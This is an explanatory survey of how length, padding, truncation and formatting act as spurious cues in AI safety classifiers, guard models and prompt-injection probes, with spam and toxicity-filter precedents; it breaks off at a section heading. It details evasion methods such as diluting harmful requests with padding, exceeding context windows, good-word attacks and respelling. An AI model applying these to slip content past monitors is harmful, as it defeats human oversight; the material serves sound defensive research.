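# Length, padding and formatting as spurious cues in AI safety classifiers

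## What does a safety classifier do, and when is a cue spurious?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, so that a larger system can block the text, flag it or let it pass. Companies now run many of these classifiers alongside large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers also train the LLM itself to refuse harmful requests, but some determined users can get around that training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for adding a separate layer of monitoring.

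Safety classifiers sometimes misjudge a text for reasons that have little to do with what it asks for. During training, a classifier may learn that long prompts, or prompts with a certain layout, tend to be labelled "harmful", and then judge by length and layout. It may also catch a harmful request that stands alone but miss the same request in the middle of ten harmless pages.

### Where the classifier sits and what it detects

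An input classifier checks the user's prompt before the main model responds. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two small open classifiers of this type, an application can then allow, block, or log the prompt, or route it to a larger model or a human reviewer. An output classifier checks the main model's response, usually together with the prompt, since a response like "yes, that would work" is hard to judge without it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls these two tasks prompt moderation (is the request unsafe?) and response moderation (is the response unsafe, given the prompt?). A classifier that is built from a language model and runs beside the main one is called a guard model.

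A probe is a small classifier that takes as input an LLM's activations, the numbers the LLM computes for each piece of text it processes. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost, whereas the main model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own computation. A company can also combine the two, using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to an LLM.

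Safety classifiers do not all detect the same thing. Toxicity detectors come from comment moderation. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a conversation. A polite request for help poisoning someone is not toxic by that definition, but guard models cover it because they work from a list of risks. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Llama Guard, Meta's open guard model, as sorting both prompts and responses by a taxonomy of risks, while WildGuard, a similar model, also judges whether a response is a refusal. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a single model that does all of this in one pass and also names the jailbreak strategy.

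A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* detects both. The model card for its smaller version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, defines a prompt as "malicious" based only on whether it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, not on whether it is harmful. The detector should therefore flag a customer's message telling an airline's chatbot to drop its instructions and write a limerick, but not a plain request for help with arson. This means a toxicity detector, a guard model and a prompt-injection detector can give three different verdicts on the same text and all be correct.

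### Scores, thresholds and errors

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, four tokens make roughly three words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has a window of 512 tokens, a little under 400 words. The HaloGuard 1.0 classifiers were trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens.

Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the system flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold fixes how many errors of each kind the system makes. Suppose an evaluator runs a classifier on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs and tries three thresholds (the numbers are invented):

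| Threshold | Harmful inputs flagged (of 100) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 120 | 92% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 30 | 80% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 60% | 0.5% |

Recall is the fraction of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that it flags. That rate is hard to keep low largely because of hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

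Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, shows little of this. A classifier that never flags anything would be right on 1,000 of the 1,100 inputs, or 91%. For this reason, Google warns in its machine learning teaching material against using accuracy on lopsided data. Real traffic is usually far more lopsided than the table. If 100 inputs in a million were harmful, the classifier at threshold 0.5 would catch 80 of them and raise about 30,000 false alarms. A false positive rate of 3% that looks tolerable in a test could therefore make the classifier unusable in a product.

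Recall and false positive rate both change with the threshold, so researchers often report AUC, which does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate. Google's *Classification* defines it as the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which here means a harmful input scoring above a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The test above contains 100,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input. The table implies an AUC of roughly 0.94, which means that the harmful input scores higher in about 94,000 of those pairs.

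AUC can miss a drop in recall on long inputs. If extra text lowered every score by 0.3, for harmful and harmless inputs alike, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But a system with its threshold fixed at 0.5 would behave as though the threshold were 0.8, and its recall could drop from, say, 80% to 60%.

### How training produces a shortcut

A developer trains a classifier on labelled examples, adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss. With cross-entropy, a common choice of loss, an example with score *p* has a loss of −log *p* if its label is "harmful" and −log(1 − *p*) if its label is "harmless". The formula uses only the score and the label, so any feature that moves scores towards the right labels lowers the loss, whether or not it is related to harm.

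A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but does not make the text harmful or harmless. Shortcut learning is relying on such a cue because it predicts the training labels well enough. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the two classes, and nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended feature. The network learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to guessing when the shapes moved.

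Developers commonly test a classifier on a randomly held-out part of their data. This part contains the same cue as the training data, so the test cannot expose a shortcut of this sort. The failure appears only under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the classifier's training data and the data it is used on.

A classifier can rely on a spurious cue even when the real signal is present, partly because simple features are easier to learn. Under cross-entropy, the correction from each example is proportional to the gap between score and label, so once an easy feature has pushed a harmful example's score to 0.98, a gap of only 0.02 remains to drive the learning of anything harder. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which is about training models to refuse rather than about classifiers, describes much the same process. It treats a prompt as a pair, *X* = (*C*, *S*), where *C* carries the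 meaning and *S* the superficial features, such as formatting and alarming vocabulary. It suggests, as an intuition rather than a proof, that fast learning of *S* leaves too little training signal for learning *C*.

Safety data contains many candidates for *S*. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, observe that developers often generate training prompts with a language model, and that these prompts follow patterns, with safe ones tending to be questions and harmful ones commands. A classifier can label much of this data correctly by distinguishing questions from commands, but it will then be more likely to flag any prompt written as a command.

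### Spurious for which task?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the literature and found very few papers that rely on the causal definition. They also note that a non-causal correlation can be useful. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could predict tides fairly well from brightness, even though brightness does not cause them.

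Length is a similar case in jailbreak detection. *Do Anything Now* (2023) examined prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and found that jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of regular prompts. Role-play was common in jailbreaks but also appeared in regular prompts. A defender could reasonably ask why a classifier should ignore the difference in length.

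Bell and Wang identify four grounds on which researchers object to a correlation: relevance to the task, generalisation to new data, likeness to human judgement, and social harm. Length has little relevance to the task because a word count does not make a request dangerous, although many-shot jailbreaking does need a long prompt to fit its demonstrations. Length also generalises poorly. It predicts harm only while attackers write long prompts and ordinary users write short ones, which changes once users begin to paste in contracts and code. Length does better on likeness to human judgement, because an experienced moderator would probably also slow down at a two-page role-play set-up. Social harm here depends on who gets blocked by mistake, and novelists and game designers would be among the most likely.

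Length carries real information about some populations of prompts, so a system can reasonably use it to choose which prompts get a second check that uses more compute. But length should not decide the verdict. One way to test whether a cue is spurious is to change it, leave the request alone, and ask whether the correct label changes. Adding a page of harmless text to a harmful request does not make it harmless, so length is a spurious cue for a harm classifier even where it predicts well. An override phrase is also spurious for a harm classifier, but not for Llama Prompt Guard 2, whose label means an attempt to override instructions. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and for safety classifiers, whoever wrote the labelling policy decides what that solution is.

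### Three failures that look alike from outside

Suppose a classifier flags a short harmful request but misses the same request when it appears inside a long harmless document. The harmless text is padding, and adding it caused the miss. At least three faults could explain this.

The classifier may have learned to use length or layout as a cue. If the harmful examples in its training data were mostly short, a long input gets a lower score regardless of its content. If they were mostly long, padding raises the score, and the classifier raises false alarms on long harmless documents and misses short harmful requests.

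Dilution, the weakening of a classifier's evidence of harm as harmful text becomes a smaller part of the input, can happen without such a bias in the data. The relevant measure is the harmful share, the fraction of the input's words or tokens that belong to the harmful text. A 60-word harmful request makes up 50% of a 120-word input but only 1% of a 6,000-word one. If a classifier averages its scores over all tokens, for example, the request's weight in the average equals its harmful share.

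An input's length and the share of it that is harmful normally change together, so it is hard to tell which one causes a drop in recall. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separates them with two sets of test inputs of matching lengths. In one set, neutral Wikipedia text surrounds a harmful sample, so the harmful share falls as the input gets longer. In the other, copies of the harmful sample fill the whole input, so the share stays at 100%. If recall drops only in the Wikipedia set, dilution is the likely cause. If it drops in both, length itself plays some part, either as a learned cue or because the model handles long inputs badly. The control is a little artificial, since forty copies of one request might look suspicious simply because of the repetition.

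In a truncation failure, the harmful text never reaches the classifier. The input exceeds the context window, the software discards the excess, and the classifier correctly judges what is left. The average jailbreak in the 2022–2023 collection is 555 tokens long, which would exceed a 512-token window. Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. This covers every token, but the sentence that makes a request harmful may land in one segment and the request in another. HaloGuard 1.0 uses overlapping windows and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. Overlap helps with text that straddles a boundary, but not with a meaning that depends on passages far apart, and it takes longer. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes instead of one.

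Each of these faults needs a different remedy. To correct a learned cue, the developer has to change the training data so that long and short texts, and plain and formatted ones, appear under both labels. To reduce dilution, the developer can change how the classifier combines its evidence or give it shorter passages in which harmful content makes up a larger share. Truncation has to be fixed in the software that feeds the classifier, so that the classifier receives the whole text. Overlapping windows don't correct a classifier's bias against bulleted lists, and balanced training data doesn't help with text the classifier never receives. Splitting can even expose a fault that long inputs had hidden, because a classifier that has learned to treat short inputs as harmless will then receive only short inputs.

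## How can a classifier learn length as a sign of harm?

Developers rarely give a classifier a prompt's length as a separate input, but the classifier can infer it from the text. A simple filter that adds up one weight per word gets larger totals from longer texts, and a language model encodes the position of every token. If the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differ in length, using that difference lowers the training loss.

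### What a length cue does to a score

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts (the numbers are again invented). Of the harmful prompts, 800 are short. Of the harmless ones, only 200 are. A short prompt is then four times as common among the harmful prompts as among the harmless ones, and a long prompt is a quarter as common. Bayes' rule turns these ratios into multipliers:

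odds of harm = odds from the content × length factor

The length factor is 4 for a short prompt and 1/4 for a long one. (The formula treats length and content as independent within each class, which is only roughly true of real text.)

A prompt's content alone might give odds of 8 to 1 that it is harmful. A short version would then have odds of 32 to 1, a score of 32/33 or 97%, while a long version would have odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. With a threshold of 90%, the system would flag the short version and pass the long one, although both make the same request.

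A classifier that ignored length would score this prompt at 8/9, or 89%, and narrowly pass both versions. The classifier therefore catches the short version only because it uses length, which also improves its performance on held-out data with the same mix of lengths. A classifier that used only length would get 80% of the verdicts on that data right and have an AUC of 0.80.

The length cue also changes how strong the evidence from a prompt's content must be to reach the threshold. A score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. A short prompt reaches that score when its content alone gives odds of 2.25 to 1, while a long prompt needs content odds of 36 to 1. A single 90% threshold therefore works like a 69% threshold on the content of short prompts and a 97% threshold on the content of long ones.

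Reversing the data, so that 800 of the harmful prompts are long and 800 of the harmless ones are short, swaps the two factors. The table adds a hard negative, a nurse's harmless question about overdoses, whose content gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is harmful.

| Training data | Prompt | Score if short | Score if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples mostly short | Harmful request (8 to 1) | 97%, flagged | 67%, missed |
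| Harmful examples mostly short | Nurse's question (3 to 1) | 92%, false alarm | 43%, passed |
| Harmful examples mostly long | Harmful request (8 to 1) | 67%, missed | 97%, flagged |
| Harmful examples mostly long | Nurse's question (3 to 1) | 43%, passed | 92%, false alarm |

In the second pair of rows, a nurse who pastes in a page of case notes triggers a false alarm, and a one-line harmful request gets through. If the harmful examples in a dataset are jailbreaks, they could easily be longer than the harmless ones, since shared jailbreaks have tended to be long.

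A factor of 4 is fairly mild. If 980 of the 1,000 harmful prompts were short and only 20 of the harmless ones were, the factor would be 49, and the long version of the harmful request would score 14%.

These factors are correct as long as the traffic resembles the training data. Padding makes them wrong because it moves a harmful request from the short group to the long group, where the classifier applies a factor it learned from a different kind of long prompt.

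The arithmetic gives the factor that a perfectly fitted classifier would use. A real classifier could rely on length more or less than that, and finding out requires experiments. Most experiments that isolate length as a learned cue use tasks other than safety.

### Length cues in other language tasks

Length cues were a known problem in language datasets before anyone built guard models. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that length helps predict the label in two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) recounts that finding and attributes such biases to the habits of the people who produced the data. It also mentions a story-completion task in which choosing the longer ending beats chance.

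The problem recurred in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training by predicting which answer people would prefer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets, in which the longer answer was preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. By the arithmetic above, these preferences justify a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7, yet the rewards had correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The models had low confidence on most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length. A correlation measures how closely rewards track length, not how much each extra word adds, so part of the mismatch may only mean that the models had learned little else.

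Schoch and Ji ran experiments on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. A developer uses in-context learning when they turn a general chatbot into a safety classifier by pasting in a dozen labelled prompts.

They used seven datasets with two labels each, covering inference, sentiment and paraphrase detection, and five open models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the basic set-up, a model saw 16 in-context examples, the eight longest from one class and the eight shortest from the other. The researchers then sorted the test items into six equal groups by length and measured accuracy for each class in each group. A model that had picked up length should do well on items about as long as the examples of their class, and worse on the rest. This pattern appeared both with in-context examples and when the researchers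 fine-tuned the models on 200 examples chosen the same way.

With prompts of 2 to 32 examples, the bias generally appeared at around eight examples and usually grew as more were added, even though the added examples were less extreme in length. In one arrangement on a paraphrase dataset, the average length gap between the classes shrank from 59 words with two examples to about 54 with 32. Model size had no consistent effect across four models of the same family, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

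Schoch and Ji also reduced the difference in length by drawing the 16 examples from the longest and shortest quarter, half or three-quarters of each class. The bias weakened but persisted. At the mildest setting on HANS, an inference dataset designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words, they report a difference of about 3 tokens between the classes, though their averages for that setting differ by only 1.6 to 2.3 words. HANS items are short, about 13 to 27 words including the prompt, so two or three words is a fair part of the range. The same difference might not matter between prompts of 500 tokens.

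When a fine-tuned model had learned to associate short texts with one class, 16 in-context examples with the lengths reversed gave it the opposite bias. Randomly chosen examples counteracted the original bias.

None of the seven tasks concerns safety. But a developer who illustrates "harmful" with eight elaborate role-play jailbreaks and "harmless" with eight one-line questions would come close to picking the longest harmful prompts and the shortest harmless ones, even though no developer would do that deliberately.

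### Harmfulness against surface features

How much a classifier uses a cue depends partly on what the cue competes with. In 2026, researchers ran 1,326 contests between pairs of text features, drawn from a list of 37, on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Each contest uses two features to form four kinds of passage. With language and code as the features, the four cells are:

| | Spanish | English |
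|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, label X | Test |
| Prose | Test | Training, label Y |

The classifier trains only on Spanish code, labeled X, and English prose, labeled Y, so language and code predict the labels equally well. It is then tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features predict different labels. If it labels Spanish prose X, it has learned language, and if it labels it Y, it has learned code. In this test, the classifier relied more on language. The 37 features form 666 pairs, of which 663 gave workable two-by-two grids. Each of these pairs was tested twice, the second time with the training and test cells swapped.

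The researchers measured each margin in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, the factor of 4 in the worked example is about 1.4. They found they could give each feature a single strength, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two features' strengths predicts the margin between them. Strengths fitted without a given pair still predicted its winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for probes.

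Features that run through the whole passage, such as its language or spelling that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. The researchers defined harmfulness as advice that would probably hurt someone who followed it, which is close to what many safety classifiers are supposed to detect.

For a probe that reads activations averaged over the passage, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose one feature shifts the average activation by +*a* or −*a*, and the other shifts it by +*b* or −*b*. The two training classes then sit at *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, and the probe learns the direction between them, *a* + *b*. A test passage in which the features disagree sits at *a* − *b*. Its score is

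(*a* − *b*) · (*a* + *b*) = |*a*|² − |*b*|²

so the feature with the larger shift wins. Making the losing feature more blatant, for instance by turning every sentence of a passage into an outrageous lie, moved the probes by only 0.2 on average. It moved the fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7, which was often enough to reverse a close contest but not a lopsided one. Decisive contests had margins of 5 or more, equivalent to a factor of at least 148.

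These contests did not test whether length beats harmfulness, because length was not one of the 37 features. The length of the passages hardly predicted which feature won. In every contest, both features matched the training labels perfectly, whereas a real length cue usually matches the labels only partly. Harmfulness became somewhat more competitive when the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, with 27 billion parameters. An AI system did most of the work, and the researcher who wrote it up gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

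### Tests on prompt-injection probes

Fewer studies directly test how length affects safety classifiers. Two studies from 2026 examine probes that detect prompt injection, but neither tests a guard model. The LongGuard experiments that separate the effect of length from that of dilution are more informative about guard models.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied agents, language models that call tools for tasks like reading email and searching files. Their probes use an agent's activations just before it acts to classify whether the tool output it has just read contains an injection. The standard test for such probes uses moments right after an injection as positive cases and other moments from the same attacked runs as negative cases.

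A baseline that used neither the model nor any of the words did almost as well on this test as the probes. Four of its seven inputs describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number. The other three measure how long the prompt is, how long the newest tool output is, and how much text the tools have returned in total up to that point. Its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. Adding the lengths raised the AUC because an injection makes the tool output longer.

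This makes a high score on the standard test hard to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the probes used length. To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with a "clean twin", the same point in the same task without the injection. The baseline's AUC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes still ranked attacks above their twins, with a median AUC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had learned something about injections. But at a threshold of 0.5, they also flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins.

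Those false alarms suggest that the probes relied more on position than on length. A clean twin lacks the injected text, so its tool output is normally shorter than the attack's, yet the probes still flagged it. Both cues come partly from AgentDojo, the simulated environment used in the study, where injections arrive at predictable moments and usually add text. Real traffic may not follow either pattern.

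Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, ran a similar check on one agent that reads both text and screenshots. They used four numbers: the step number, the total number of steps, the prompt's length and the change in length from its clean version. When the injection was text in the page or in a tool's output, these numbers separated attacked from clean steps perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771.

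The perfect score follows from how the data was built, since the change in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every step with injected text. A deployed monitor could not measure this change because it would have no clean version to compare with. When the injection was a banner drawn on the screenshot, which adds almost no tokens, the four numbers gave a score of only 0.614. The low scores of the text probes show that a probe may not make full use of a length cue, even one that separates the classes perfectly.

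### The length of a conversation

Length can also mean the number of turns in a conversation, and the clearest case of a length artifact in safety research involves turn count. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict whether a multi-turn jailbreak would succeed. They generated 7,525 conversations by using Crescendo, an attack that begins innocuously and escalates, against four language models. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its wording or meaning, and described each conversation as a path from one embedding to the next. Simple classifiers trained on the shape of these paths predicted success with an AUC of 0.991.

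Almost all of this came from how the experiment ended its conversations. A conversation stopped as soon as the attack succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight. A classifier could therefore identify failures by counting turns. Removing the number of turns from the inputs did not change the AUC, because the total length of the path also grows with every turn and became the main cue. Removing a spurious cue does little good if other inputs contain the same information.

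The researchers then fixed the length at six turns, which left 2,926 conversations. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the embedding and the classifier. About 30% of the conversations the classifiers flagged were successful attacks, compared with 22% of the whole set. So a modest signal remained in features such as long unbroken declines along some coordinates and the timing of unusual values. The first two turns alone gave an AUC of 0.61, so some of this signal appeared early.

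Using a simple model with bell-shaped distributions, Ozmen and Majumdar attribute 95% of the original separation between the groups (measured as a squared distance) to length. That figure may be somewhat high, because the six-turn set leaves out the attacks that succeeded fastest and has a much lower success rate than the full set's 70%. Some of the drop in AUC could come from this change in the mix of attacks.

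Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the classifiers were separating successful attacks from failed ones rather than harmful conversations from harmless ones. The original score would also be of little use to a live monitor, because every conversation starts short and nobody knows in advance when it will end.

### Cases where length explains less

Even when a difference in length could explain a result, it doesn't always do so. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception, used a measure computed from a model's activations that is higher when the model lies. The prompts that told the model to lie were longer, and longer text raises the measure by itself. A second run therefore added neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The filler closed about a quarter of the gap between honest and lying prompts, and the AUC stayed at 1.000. The run covered only 20 geographical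 facts and one model of 1.5 billion parameters.

Chatbot refusals are a looser comparison, because the chatbot judges harm itself, without a separate classifier. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that wrongly refuse to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form. Across nine models, the refused texts were about as long as the texts overall. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Qwen leaned towards refusing shorter texts and Mistral towards refusing longer ones, so the models did not consistently treat either long or short texts as harmful.

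*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) includes a small check on a judge that scores responses for harmfulness, which is closer to an output classifier. The responses were all refusals, 6 to 95 words long. Their length had a correlation of 0.21 with harm score, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in scores. The check did not vary length on its own, and longer refusals may also contain more that a judge could object to.

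A detector can raise more false alarms on long inputs without having learned length as a cue. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) traces such a rise to the rule for combining scores, because a detector that checks a document piece by piece has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer document. This makes benchmarks such as *LongPIBench* (2026) harder to interpret. Most prompt-injection detectors in that benchmark either flagged nearly all long inputs or failed to detect the injections. A detector that had learned to treat length as a sign of harm would flag nearly all long inputs, but so would an unbiased detector that combines hundreds of separate verdicts. The missed injections could come from learning length as a sign of harmlessness, or from dilution by the surrounding text.

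## What did spam filters and early toxicity detectors show?

Spammers padded their messages with harmless words long before anyone built a guard model. Spam filters in the early 2000s were simple enough that researchers could work out why this worked and how many words it took. Researchers later found the same weakness in toxicity detectors, which were even easier to mislead with altered spelling.

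### How innocent words outvote spam

Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in an email as a separate piece of evidence. The filter learns from labelled email how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter gives positive weights to words that are more common in spam and negative weights to words that are more common in legitimate email. It blocks a message if the total weight of its words exceeds a threshold. Adding enough words with negative weights will bring any message under the threshold, even though every spam word keeps its full weight.

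In a filter that adds up word weights, a word with a weight of zero has no effect, so padding works only if the filter has learned to treat the added words as signs of legitimate email. Neutral text is enough to lower the result when a classifier averages its scores, because it dilutes the average.

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded one short spam message that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, had both caught. They made 1,000 versions at each of seven lengths, from 10 to 400 added words. With 50 common English words added, SpamBayes marked only 16 of the 1,000 versions as spam and classed the rest as unsure. With 100 words, it passed 943 as legitimate. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped only a little, since 735 versions still passed at 100 words and all of them at 200. CRM114 caught every version, and common words tended to raise its spam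 score. The test used a single message, so it shows that padding could work but not how often.

A larger test followed in 2005. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, they estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

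| Source of the added words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Backfires | Backfires |
| Common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words typical of ordinary text and rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Words found by testing the filter, quick search | 59 | 20 |
| Words found by testing the filter, long search | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used them. In Wittel and Wu's earlier experiment, however, adding 400 such words got most versions of a message past SpamBayes, so the effect of this padding depended on the filter and its training data.

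The maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer misses than naive Bayes on ordinary email, but it was easier to defeat for anyone who could test messages against it. It relied more heavily on a few features. Its most negative weight provided 63% of the score reduction needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, attacks required 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

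### Retraining and splitting

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Without it, padding spam with words found by testing the filter cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. When they added padded spam to the training data and gave it extra weight, both filters returned to within 1.5% of the amount of spam they had blocked before the attack.

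That result is probably somewhat optimistic. Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight based on performance on the test data, and the padding in the retest appears to come from the same word lists as in the training data. A filter can clearly unlearn a known list of good words, but it may not keep up with a spammer who looks for new ones. Lowd and Meek say that they "assume (and hope!)" it can.

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a filter that divides each email into segments and blocks the email if at least one segment is spam, so innocent words in one segment can't cancel the evidence in another. It withstood padding better than comparable filters that classify the email as a whole. The simplest version cuts each email in half, which works if the padding is all at one end. Another version splits the email by the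 words' weights, which doesn't depend on where the padding is.

In a 2005 experiment, Webb and colleagues camouflaged spam by mixing it with portions of legitimate email. The accuracy of four filters, which had been as high as 98%, dropped to between 50% and 75%. Training the filters on equal parts normal and camouflaged messages improved their accuracy on the camouflaged ones.

### Perspective and altered spelling

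In early 2017, Google and its unit Jigsaw launched Perspective, a toxicity detector for online comments. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 24 February with nine phrases from its demonstration page. Misspelling the insults or breaking them up with punctuation or spaces reduced the toxicity scores from 79–91% to 2–20%. Negating the insults, for example by denying that anyone was stupid, reduced the scores only to 65–84%. Perspective at that time seems to have responded mainly to particular words and little to how the sentence used them.

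Respelling removes the evidence of harm, while padding leaves that evidence in place and adds evidence against it. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tried to undo respelling before scoring the text, using a filter that finds disguised versions of listed words and restores the normal spelling. They took 24 toxic comments and generated 1,000 respelled variants of each, at two levels of distortion. Perspective's average score was below 0.5 for 18 of the comments at the lower level and for 22 at the higher one. With the filter, the averages were within 0.03 of the original scores for 21 and 20 comments respectively, and processing took about twice as long.

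The list of words to restore came from the same 24 comments, so the filter was given in advance the words it had to find. It would also not help against padding, since the added words are ordinary and correctly spelled.

Perspective changed during this work. Between February and September 2017, its scores rose for the original toxic comments and fell for the negated ones.

### Seven hate-speech models

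Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, brought the good-word attack to hate speech. They rebuilt seven models from four earlier papers. Two of them read short sequences of characters and had trained on Wikipedia comments. The other five read words and had trained on tweets. The models did well on their own kind of data but poorly on each other's: F1, averaged over both classes, was 0.70 to 0.86 on a model's own dataset and 0.11 to 0.51 on the rest. (F1 combines recall with precision, the fraction of flagged texts that are really hateful.)

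The padding test added between 10 and 50 random words to each hateful text. The table gives F1 on the hateful class for padding made of common English words. CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that process the words in order.

| Model | Training data | No padding | Padding | Padding, after training on padded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
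| Small neural network, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets, hateful or not | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets, racist or sexist or neither | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| LSTM, words | Tweets, racist or sexist or neither | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, words | Tweets, hateful or offensive or neither | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

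The same network scored 0.64 when trained on one set of tweets and 0.18 when trained on another, so the training data mattered a great deal. The last model barely reacted to padding, which Gröndahl and colleagues attribute to its labels. Most of its non-hateful examples were offensive tweets, and common English words are not evidence that a tweet is offensive.

The paper's title refers to a test that added a single positive word and removed all the spaces. F1 fell to between 0.00 and 0.01 for the word-level models and from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55 for the character-level ones. To a word-level model, a sentence without spaces is one unknown word, so almost nothing remains to offset the positive word. Removing the spaces alone had already lowered F1 to 0.00 or 0.01 for the word-level models and to 0.54 and 0.56 for the character-level ones, so the added word seems to have contributed very little.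 The same combination lowered Perspective's scores for the nine 2017 phrases from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37.

Character-level models were less affected by run-together and misspelled words because such words keep most of their original character sequences. That explanation doesn't apply to padding, which leaves the words intact and lowered the F1 of both character-level models by about a third. The comparison between the two types of model is also imperfect because the character-level models had trained on Wikipedia comments, which are longer than tweets. The same amount of padding would leave a larger share of harmful text in a longer comment.

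Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the problem to classifiers judging by "prevalence" instead of "presence". Hateful material makes a text hateful no matter how much ordinary material surrounds it, and nothing in a standard classifier reflects this. They also argue that enough material typical of one class can in principle force any text classifier to choose that class. This seems too strong, since adding harmless segments doesn't necessarily change the result of a rule that flags a text whenever one segment looks harmful, like the one in Jorgensen and colleagues' spam filter.

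### Distractors and a denoising defence

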